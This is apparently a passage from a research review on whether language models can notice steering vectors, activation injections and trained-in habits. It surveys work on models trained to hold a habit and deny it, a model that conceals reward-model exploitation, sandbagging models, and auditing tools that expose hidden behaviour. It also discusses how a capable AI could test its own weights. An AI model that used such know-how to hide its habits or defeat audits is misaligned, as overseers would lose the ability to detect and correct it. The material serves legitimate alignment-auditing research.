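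False alarms are a further problem when a constraint is rare. Anthropic expected Fable's limit to affect about three requests in 10,000. Suppose the limit had used steering, and Fable could detect steering 20% of the time. Fable would catch an average of 0.6 cases per 10,000 requests. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of 1%. At that rate, Fable would also raise about 100 false alarms per 10,000 requests, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Fable could do better by considering the subject of each request, since the limit applied only to requests about building advanced language models.

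An injection can also make a model less likely to notice that its output has been altered. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If he also injected the bread vector into the activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. The stroke patients who saw a motionless rubber hand made a similar mistake when they had just tried to move, because they judged what had happened by their intention, which, unlike the model's, was real.

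In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations matched the word's vector less than when he asked them to think about it, but still more than normal. Wegner found a similar effect in people told not to think about a white bear.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Asking a steered model a yes-or-no question can be misleading. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" whatever the question. In their later work on training, Hahami and colleagues compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, answers to both kinds of question shifted towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount. Lindsey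 had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such shift, so a bias towards "yes" explains the small model's apparent success but not that of Opus 4.1.

Llama could still identify which of ten sentences researchers had altered, with up to 88% accuracy, but only for injections in early layers. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B's accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. It located 90% of injections at the first layer but only 38% of equally strong ones six layers later. A model that fails one such test may pass another, so a single failure is weak evidence that it can't detect steering.

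In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words. If the models had been identifying the injected concept imperfectly, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. Making up the concept is confabulation, although the initial detection may be real.

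They supported this by writing the injected word into the conversation before asking the question. This raised the rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, but raised the rate of detection by at most 11. When nothing was injected, the models never claimed to detect an injection, even with the word in the conversation.

Part of the 54% probably comes from a tendency to say "yes" rather than from detection. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at settings where this problem was small, it sometimes claimed to feel as though it had hands, and at one setting it did so in 29% of answers. Qwen said "yes" more often to the question about injected thoughts than to any of these control questions, so it does detect some injections, but less often than the 54% implies.

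A model that detects only that something is wrong doesn't know what its constraint is. However, the AI in Soares's story started with even less, a delay at the laboratory, and went on to find its suppressor. How likely a model is to discover its constraint after noticing that something is wrong depends on whether it has the time and tools to investigate.

### Signals that fade before the answer

A model can also detect an injection internally and still deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the opening of a conversation. They then turned the steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. They had fixed the text of the opening in advance, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own words. The only evidence left was in the *cache*, the intermediate results that a model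 stores for earlier tokens and uses to process later ones.

The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model's answers alone would suggest that it had noticed nothing. But the researchers also used a *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. They had steered layers 21 to 42 of 64. A preference for "yes" appeared around layer 48, came close to 100% around layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

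Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their larger models. When the models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection. A logit lens is a rough tool because middle layers may not use the same format as the last one. But both groups compared trials with and without injections, so the format alone can't explain the difference.

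Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then gave Qwen a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. The document had this effect without any change to the weights, so a model that denies a limit could start to reveal it in its answers after a user pastes an article into the conversation.

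The effect isn't reliable. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen was nearly as accurate without any explanation of how injection works when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed more prominent than usual. Adding a page of meaningless filler raised its accuracy on this question from 68% to 84%. So the document's argument can't be the only thing that matters, and it is unclear what else in a prompt might make the signal show up in a model's answers.

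Qwen also did about as well when the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. It could detect that something had affected it, but apparently not how. It was better at identifying the injected concept. When it chose from a list of nine, the best prompt gave almost perfect results for "programming" and 89% for "death", though it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that steering makes the injected word more likely anyway, so choosing it from a list doesn't prove that the model recognised anything.

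### How the default "no" works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection leads to a report in Gemma-3-27B. They used a tool that breaks activations down into *features*, patterns that each respond to something specific. In the layers just after the injection, features they call *evidence carriers* respond more strongly as the added vector gets stronger. Different concepts trigger different carriers. In later layers, *gate* features favour the answer "no", and the carriers reduce their activity.

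The model therefore outputs a denial unless there is enough evidence of an injection to turn the gates down. This would explain why false alarms are rare and why weak injections go unreported.

OLMo-3.1-32B has public versions from each stage of training, so the researchers could find out when this ability appears. The version from the end of pretraining claimed injections about as often when there were none. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers didn't help. The ability appeared only after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The researchers then repeated this step themselves, starting from the fine-tuned model and using 5,000 pairs:

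| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| Copying the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Training on pairs from any one subject area in the data produced at least a little of the ability to notice alterations, even when the pairs were not about introspection. Developers can therefore make a model better at this without intending to.

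Training can also block detection by accident. Weakening the model's trained tendency to refuse raised detection considerably, perhaps because the same training teaches models to deny having thoughts. False alarms rose modestly. Training one small vector that is added to the model's activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The model evidently had most of the ability already, but its default answer of "no" masked it.

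Locating an alteration is a separate skill that develops earlier. Fornasiere and colleagues found that by the end of pretraining, OLMo could tell which of two sentences contained random noise. DPO, a later stage of fine-tuning, made the model less likely to say "yes" when it was uncertain, but no less sensitive to the noise. DPO may mainly add a sensible threshold for reporting noise.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looked for the gate in the model's own components rather than in features from a separate tool. It tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten numbered words, and the researchers altered the activations at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". On average, the models were correct on about 44% to 66% of altered trials, compared with about 10% for guessing, although the researchers had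 first selected the concepts that worked best.

They then swapped the output of selected *attention heads*, the parallel units within each attention step, between an altered run and a normal one, and found two small groups with different effects. Thirty-two *gate heads* in the middle layers, at most about 4% of all heads, affect whether the model reports a change at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position it reports. For example, if the gate heads' output comes from a run with word 3 altered, and the router heads' output from a run with word 7 altered, the model usually answers "7".

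When the researchers gave the gate heads their normal output, the models more often answered "none", even though the router heads still had information about the altered position. No experiment on stroke patients has separated retained information from the ability to report it this cleanly.

A designer may not be able to rely on closing the gate, because the gate heads influenced the answers but did not fully control them. The thresholds were also fragile. When the researchers shuffled the numbers on the ten words, Llama-3.1-8B reported a change on 87% of trials where there was none.

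### Why a model can learn to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa give a mathematical reason to expect that training can teach a model to notice steering. Steering adds αv to the activations, where v is the vector and α its strength. A detector has to separate this change from the normal variation in activations between prompts. Let Σ be the table that records how much each activation normally varies and which ones vary together. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best possible detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

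SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The ratio is the distance, in standard deviations, between the detector's average scores with and without steering. The term Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to activations that normally vary little.

For a small example, suppose a model has just two activations that vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1. A vector of length 2 could go entirely into either:

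| Strength α | Vector in the noisy activation | Vector in the quiet activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SNR 0.2, right 54% of the time | SNR 2, right 84% of the time |
| 2 | SNR 0.4, right 58% of the time | SNR 4, right 98% of the time |
| 4 | SNR 0.8, right 66% of the time | SNR 8, almost always right |

The percentages are for a detector that must tell steered from unsteered cases when both are equally common. Both vectors are the same length, but one is ten times as detectable. Someone who wanted to hide steering would choose a weak vector along directions where the activations vary a lot. But the vector must also change the model's behaviour, which limits how weak it can be.

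The vector also gets harder to hide as the model processes more tokens. If the normal variation were independent from one token to the next, averaging over n tokens would multiply the ratio by √n. A ratio of 0.2 on one token would reach 2 after 100 tokens and 20 after 10,000. Real activations are correlated across tokens, so the ratio would grow more slowly, but a long project would still give a detector much more evidence than one short answer.

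These figures are upper limits, because the best detector knows v and what the activations would have been without it. A model has to learn both from examples. Rivera and Africa trained adapters for seven models, using 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 others:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% |
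| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. Detection rose sharply with injection strength, as the formula predicts. Gemma detected almost no injections below a strength of 1 and more than 90% of them at 2.

The trained models rarely detected vectors unlike those in training. Rivera and Africa used ten other methods to make vectors for the same purpose, all of the same length. When a method's vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, Gemma detected 64% to 96% of them. For the three methods whose vectors pointed elsewhere, it detected 1% to 9%. It had learned to recognise a particular family of directions, much as the adapter for compressed models had learned to recognise particular fingerprints.

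The training may have partly caused this failure. Some training examples contained random vectors, and the trained Gemma dismissed 94% of random vectors in a later test, so it may have learned to treat unfamiliar changes as harmless. The training also damaged its other abilities, cutting its score on school mathematics problems from 83% to 13%, though the Qwen models lost less.

### Noticing without resisting

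Rivera and Africa tested whether models trained to detect steering could compensate for it, by steering them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The trained models gave the wrong answer more often than the originals did. The rate rose from 14% to 40% for Gemma and from 21% to 35% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The training also made Qwen more willing to comply with harmful requests, even without steering.

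Under strong steering, the original models often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the wrong answer, so they only appeared to resist. The trained models stayed fluent and gave wrong answers. Still, detecting the steering clearly didn't protect them. Rivera and Africa think the trained model turns the vector into a verbal report but never uses it to correct the rest of its computation.

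Models sometimes correct themselves without any such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions, began an explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although this one included an irrelevant law from optics.

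Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered trials. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 trials without steering had a restart, so steering caused the restarts.

The model corrected itself mostly in response to its own text. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama an off-topic beginning and let it continue, it stopped to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. The steered model stopped to correct itself in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. Steering produced the visible mistake and also made the model less likely to react to it. The text doesn't fully explain how the steered model then stayed on topic, because its writing improved about twice as much after a correction as it did when the researchers gave it an on-topic beginning of the same length.

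A model can notice a constraint without detecting anything in its activations, by reading what it has written and seeing that it is wrong. Telling Llama to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. But the steering was easy to notice because the researchers had chosen subjects unrelated to the question. A vector that only made an explanation of probability slightly worse would leave much less in the text to notice.

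### States that affect choices but not reports

Steering a model's activations can influence what it does later, even when the text contains no clue that steering occurred. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models describe two imaginary zones with meaningless names such as "Zone K7". They then reprocessed the same text, adding a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states wherever it concerned one of the zones. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. In five of seven models, the choice shifted clearly towards a zone with a pleasant vector and away from one with an unpleasant vector.

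A trace of the vector influenced the models' choices, but it did not necessarily carry the information that someone had altered them. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and the models predicted that a stranger who had never been to either zone would make the same choice. The vector had apparently made the zone seem good or bad, as a smell might affect someone's opinion of a room without their noticing it.

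Another experiment comes closer to showing that a model can notice an alteration. Berg and Kaiser told one model, OLMo-2-32B, that they had applied an unspecified "adjustment" to it, and gave it tools for controlling the adjustment. When the adjustment was an unpleasant vector, the model regularly removed it, and did so more often when the vector was stronger. It removed random vectors significantly less often. But the model already knew there was an adjustment. It had also written some text under the adjustment's influence first, so it may have judged the adjustment by reading that text.

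Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, took a vector that other researchers had linked to pain and added it to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they worked on neutral tasks. He then asked each model whether anything had changed and, if so, what. As a control, he put the same questions to the same model when it saw only the altered text, so that he could subtract what the model could infer from the text alone.

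Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, yet a probe on the activations just before the model's report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. When the same model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness vector.

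"Pain" may be the wrong name for this vector. When Ferrara asked steered models to complete the phrase "I feel", they wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never mentioned physical pain, so a model might be right not to choose "pain" from a list. But a wrong name can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed.

A trained habit of denying feelings doesn't seem to explain why the models failed to report the vector either. Ferrara also tested versions of two models with an adapter that removes this habit, and they still didn't report it. An adapter trained on 80 tasks did enable the smaller models to name the state correctly on all 40 new tasks, but when he trained it on some states and tested it on others, it mostly failed. These models are therefore more like the compressed ones, which had a trace but no working readout, than like Macar's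 Gemma, which had a readout that was blocked by default.

In an earlier experiment, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara tested eight models from seven families on a wider range of alterations. None could detect alterations to its computation better than chance, though the information was present inside the model. This result conflicts with the successes in other experiments, but Ferrara's comparison was stricter. A model's reports had to beat both what could be inferred from the text and its own reports about random changes that disrupted its output just as much.

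### Whether this counts as introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these successes may come from a general sensitivity to anything odd. Lindsey's trials were either normal or steered, so the model's activations had been altered in every trial where something was unusual. To test whether models could tell steering from other oddities, Singh and colleagues added a condition with no steering but an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

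Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed Lindsey's original test with few false alarms, but they also often described the odd prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that the text had been changed, the models still couldn't tell altered activations from altered text. Llama tended to answer that someone had altered its activations, and Qwen that nothing had happened.

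Even a model that could tell them apart might not be introspecting in their sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector exceeds a certain length. The rule would often be right, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it wouldn't represent that state as its own.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects this standard and keeps to Lindsey's criteria, under which detecting an internal change can be enough to count as introspection. The study also provides some evidence against the simplest version of the objection. When the researchers replaced a numbered word in the prompt with the concept's name, without an injection, the models rarely named that position. But the researchers did not test prompts as disruptive as those of Singh and colleagues.

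Rubin and colleagues are cautious for another reason. A simple probe can find an altered sentence even in an untrained network, so a model that reports the location may only be passing on information that is very easy to read. Its success is weak evidence that it could report subtler facts, such as why it gave an answer.

Even a general signal that something is unusual is a problem for a designer who wants a model to be unaware of its constraints, because it can prompt the model to look for the cause without identifying steering specifically. Singh and colleagues' finding that strange prompts also trigger the signal is still useful to the designer. Users send strange prompts all the time and steering is probably much rarer, so the model has a good reason to ignore the signal. Singh and colleagues add that training could probably teach models to tell the two apart, which would remove that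 reason.

### Model size and detection

The most capable Claude models did best in Lindsey's experiments, but among the others, success was not strongly related to capability. Some older models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests.

The clearest trend comes from small models, among which the larger ones identified injections more accurately. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama models which of five sentences contained an injection, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. At the best settings, the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing, the 3-billion model was right about 65% of the time, and the 8-billion model about 88%. When Gemma models with 2 to 26 billion parameters had to say which of two injections was stronger, accuracy also rose with size, from about 85% to 95%.

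Above that size, the pattern is inconsistent. With the document about introspection, Qwen2.5-72B reached 89%, up from 70% for Qwen-32B, but Llama-70B did worse than guessing. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the Llama with 405 billion parameters detected fewer injections than the Qwen with 235 billion. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't tell whether Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself more often because of its size, its design or its training. These comparisons mix model families, so they can't isolate the effect of size.

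Training can matter more than size: a small model trained on the right kind of vector can notice steering that a much larger model misses. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned the three Llama models on examples of their own altered activations, then tested them with ten sentences. Averaged over many layers and steering strengths, the smallest model improved from 10% to 61%, while the 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 17% to 28%. In Rivera and Africa's experiment, a trained Gemma model with 9 billion parameters detected slightly more injections than a trained Llama model with 70 billion.

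## Models trained to have a habit and deny it

Compression and steering change a model without training it. Developers more often use training, which can leave a model with a habit such as flattering users or favouring one side in a debate. Such a habit is an imposed constraint because it changes what the model says. In February 2026, researchers released models they had trained to have a habit and then to deny it. These are the closest existing systems to a model built not to acknowledge what its makers put into it.

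### How the researchers made the models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models for testing *alignment auditing*, the search for unwanted behaviour in an AI. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 habits. Some habits, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every answer. Others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

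The researchers instilled each habit in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the habit and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests that had revealed the habit in PRISM-4, and these models began to display it whenever the prompt identified them as PRISM-4.

Many of the models admitted their habit when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They had an automated interviewer try to extract confessions from another model playing PRISM-4. The interviewer used direct questions, role-play and *prefills*, in which it writes the first words of the answer and the model has to continue. Another model then rewrote each confession to remove the admission. Some AuditBench models learned to copy the rewritten answers through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Others were trained with *Kahneman-Tversky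 optimisation* (KTO), which also pushed them away from the original confessions. The researchers instilled each of 14 habits in two ways and trained denial in two ways, which produced 56 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues give these average confession rates on new prompts:

| Source of the habit | Before denial training | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 9% | 1% |
| Documents | 51% | 2% |

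SFT also lowered the rates, but by less. An answer counted as a confession only if the model described its actual habit. All 56 models kept their habits and showed them more strongly than the original Llama did.

### Unaware or only silent

Sheshadri and colleagues take the models' confessions before denial training as a sign that the models are aware of their habits. This is convincing for the models trained on documents. Half of their answers contained a confession until the researchers penalised confessing, and nothing in the later training would have made them forget what they had read. But these models knew about the habit from reading about it rather than from noticing it in themselves.

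The models trained on transcripts are more relevant to built-in unawareness. About 91 of every 100 answers contained no confession before the denial training, and 99 contained none after it, so that training can explain only about eight of the 99. Most of these models never confessed reliably, although prefills got some of them to confess. But the questions were vague, and a model might have some information about how it treats Anthropic researchers and still not mention it when asked whether it has any quirks.

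One way to look for knowledge a model doesn't report is to stop it from answering as an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigating AI up to ten guesses at each model's habit. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With a tool that made the model continue many pieces of plain text, it succeeded in 87% of runs on document models with SFT denial training and 83% on those with KTO. The denial training had evidently changed little beyond what these models said as PRISM-4. On transcript models with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

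Some transcript models did reveal their habits. When the investigator had the model that praises Anthropic researchers write the *user's* side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Its training had scored only the assistant's messages, not the user's. This trace of the habit affected the model's behaviour, but it is not a self-report because the model was not describing itself.

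A test from criminal investigation might separate silence from ignorance more directly. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, does this with multiple-choice questions. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto calculates a direction

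w = average of (activations at the correct option − mean activations at the wrong options)

For a new question, each option's score is the product x·w, where x is the vector of activations at that option. If four options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3 and the model chooses the first, it is probably hiding an answer it knows, because the second option scores much higher. If all four scores were close together, the model probably never knew the answer.

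In one test, a model had learned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. The method still picked out the correct answer about 85% of the time, compared with 30% for questions the model couldn't answer. After researchers used *unlearning*, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, the rate fell to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. Dingeto tested facts rather than habits, and acknowledges that a model trained to evade the test can defeat it. But an auditor could try the same approach on an AuditBench model by listing its real habit alongside three false ones.

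### An adapter that makes models report their habits

Researchers can also add the readout that a silent model seems to lack. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed the method that Izawa and colleagues later extended to compressed models. They first chose 682 habits in eight categories and gave them to copies of a model M. One copy behaved like a dishonest car mechanic who plays down safety problems, one mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, and one added mistakes when asked to correct someone's spelling. Each copy consists of M and its own small adapter Δᵢ, which produces the habit.

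They then trained one further adapter, A, to work with all the copies in its training set. At each step, they attached A to a few copies and asked a general question x, such as whether the model had any unusual tendencies. They adjusted A, and nothing else, to make the correct description y more likely:

loss(A) = −average of log p(y | x), calculated with M + Δᵢ + A

For the dishonest mechanic, y might be "I play down safety problems in cars". Like the adapter for compressed models, A can lower the loss on all the copies only by using the internal differences between them, which here are the effects of Δᵢ.

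An adapter trained this way also reports habits that don't exist. To reduce this, the researchers collected A's reports on a tenth of the copies, which they had set aside. They had another model score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy, then used direct preference optimisation to make A favour the accurate ones.

With the finished adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their habit correctly at least once. None of the copies used to train the adapter had learned to deny anything, so it had not been trained to overcome denial. An investigating AI identified the habit in 59% of runs when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be smaller.

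This is the best evidence that denial training leaves the trace in place, including in most of the transcript models. It is weaker evidence that the models had been aware of their habits all along, since the adapter may have turned the trace into words. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly draws out an ability the model already has. On a 14-billion-parameter model, an adapter of width 1 in a single layer reached 69% of the full adapter's performance. Even one fixed vector, added at one layer, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A single vector can't hold descriptions of hundreds of habits, so the model itself must have done most of the translation.

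They also used a logit lens to look inside a model that adds a safety warning to every sentence. Words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last layers unless the adapter was attached. This resembles the hidden "yes" that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in steered models. However, a model that is always about to write a safety warning should have such words in its middle layers anyway, so they may come from the habit itself rather than from a blocked report of it.

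The count of 50 models leaves out A's many false reports. A often makes a model claim a habit from A's training even when the model has none of those habits. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*). With A attached, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33% of answers, but AuditBench models, none of which sandbag, did so in 16%. A single report from the adapter is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the model has the habit.

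### Many habits with one purpose

The adapter was less successful with a model whose habits all serve the same aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of *reward models*, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. It has 52 habits, each of which should raise the score a reward model gives, and it was also trained to conceal what it was doing.

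Shenoy and colleagues asked this model 100 general questions. It admitted to two of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. Training had instilled 15 of those 16 directly, and the model had picked up the other by generalising. But it never said it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

The adapter's training may explain this, because each copy had one main habit to report and no deeper aim behind it. Or the aim may exist inside the model in a form the adapter can't read. In either case, a system can report many effects of a constraint without reporting the constraint itself. This would give only limited protection to a designer who wanted the system to stay unaware, because a capable model that read its own list of 16 habits might well work out what they had in common.

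The adapter also worked less well on habits that were there from the start. Usually, a model acquires its habit after the researchers have chosen the original M, so the habit is a departure from M. For two AuditBench habits, Shenoy and colleagues instead used the model that already had the habit as M, and correct reports fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%. Compressed models may have a similar problem, since they have no normal state to compare themselves with. But neither AuditBench model had ever confessed without the adapter, so even a habit that is part of the starting model can become reportable.

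### Two readings of the effect of size

Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on new habits of the same kinds as those in training. With the adapters, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without them, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

Without the adapter, the largest model was no better than the smallest at reporting how training had changed it, despite having 23 times as many parameters. This suggests that unawareness could persist as models get larger. If so, a habit that goes unreported in one model may also go unreported in its larger successor.

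*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a study of much larger models, supports the same conclusion. It asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and measured how often they did. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 1 would be perfect. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24, but it was just as high (0.28) when they were asked about capable AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than small models, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

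The same adapter training produced twice as many correct reports in the largest model as in the smallest, either because the trace was easier to read there or because the larger model was better at putting it into words. Anything that creates a readout would therefore end the unawareness more thoroughly in a more capable model. Training can create a readout without anyone intending it, as Macar and colleagues found when ordinary preference training taught OLMo to detect injections.

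The two results are compatible, because one concerns what a model reports by default and the other what it reports after a small change. The second seems more important for a forecast, because developers who make models larger also train them in new ways, any of which might create a readout by accident.

Neither result supports broad conclusions. The trend rests on three models from one family, none above 14 billion parameters, and the smallest may have had less to report because it learned its habits less thoroughly. The 77.3% applies only to familiar kinds of habit. On AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 10%, even as the researchers added more categories of habit to the training. Adapters for the 70-billion-parameter Llama did considerably better there, but Llama and Qwen differ in more than size, so size may not explain the difference.

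### How little training produces awareness of a habit

Some models can describe a learned habit without any adapter for reporting. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a habit, such as choosing risky gambles, but never described it. The models could then describe what they tended to do, an ability the researchers called *behavioural self-awareness*.

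Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces it. They compared adapters of width 32 in every layer with an adapter of width 1 in one layer, and also with a single steering vector. The figures are the share of answers that they classed as self-aware:

| Learned habit | Width 32, all layers | Width 1, one layer | One steering vector |
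|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The smallest possible adapter did almost as well as the large one. A developer who trains a constraint into a model with examples may therefore get an accurate self-report as a side effect.

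These rates are far above the 9% for AuditBench's transcript models, probably because the questions were much easier. For example, Bozoukov and colleagues asked whether the model preferred risk or safety and told it to answer with one word. A vector that makes risk attractive would produce the answer "risk" even if the model had no information about its own choices. The same objection applies when a model names the word it was trained to get a user to say, since the training makes that word more likely. The results are good evidence that training a model to have a habit also leads it to give the right answer about the habit, but weaker evidence that the model has information about itself.

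The vectors for different habits had almost nothing in common. When the researchers applied a vector for risk-taking to questions about insecure code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers showed self-awareness. Removing one habit's direction from the other's vector made hardly any difference. So a designer is unlikely to find a single direction for self-awareness that could be erased to keep a model unaware of all its constraints. Each constraint would have its own direction, and erasing it might also remove the constraint, because the same vector produces both the habit and the report of it.

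### Finding a habit without asking about it

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do without self-report altogether. They train a model on blatant examples of a habit that they suspect it has, but let only a small, random share of the weights change. A model that already has the habit has less to learn, much as a lapsed pianist improves faster than a beginner. They measure

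R = (strength of the habit after training a share p of the weights) / (strength after training all of them)

Suppose a suspect model scores 6 out of 10 after training 10% of the weights and 8 after training all of them, which gives an R of 0.75. A model without the habit might score 1 and 8, for an R of about 0.13. If p is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn equally well.

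The method separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were based on, most clearly when the researchers trained 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights. All seven had learned their habit from transcripts and gone through KTO, the combination that Sheshadri and colleagues had found hardest to audit. The training examples didn't have to match the habit exactly. For the model that is sceptical of laws on AI, the examples were answers that dismissed internal safety checks and favoured releasing advanced models quickly.

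Kane and colleagues chose these seven models because they displayed their habits clearly, and did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to suspect roughly the right habit before making the examples. And the method can't distinguish a model that knows its habit but doesn't report it from one that is unaware of it, since both would relearn the habit quickly. It does show that denial training offers only narrow protection, because the training changes what a model says about itself but leaves the habit in the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds the habit concentrated there along one main direction of change.

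A capable AI could run this test on itself if it had a copy of its weights and the tools to train that copy. In a similar way, Fan and colleagues' largest model partly repaired a damaged copy of itself.

### What denial costs the people who rely on self-reports

Asking a model about itself is the easiest check an overseer has, and sometimes it works. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) studied versions of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly harmful after training on wrong answers to trivia questions. These versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model did. After further training corrected their behaviour, they rated themselves as less harmful. The bad ratings would have given a developer an early warning, but training the models to deny any fault would have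 removed that warning.

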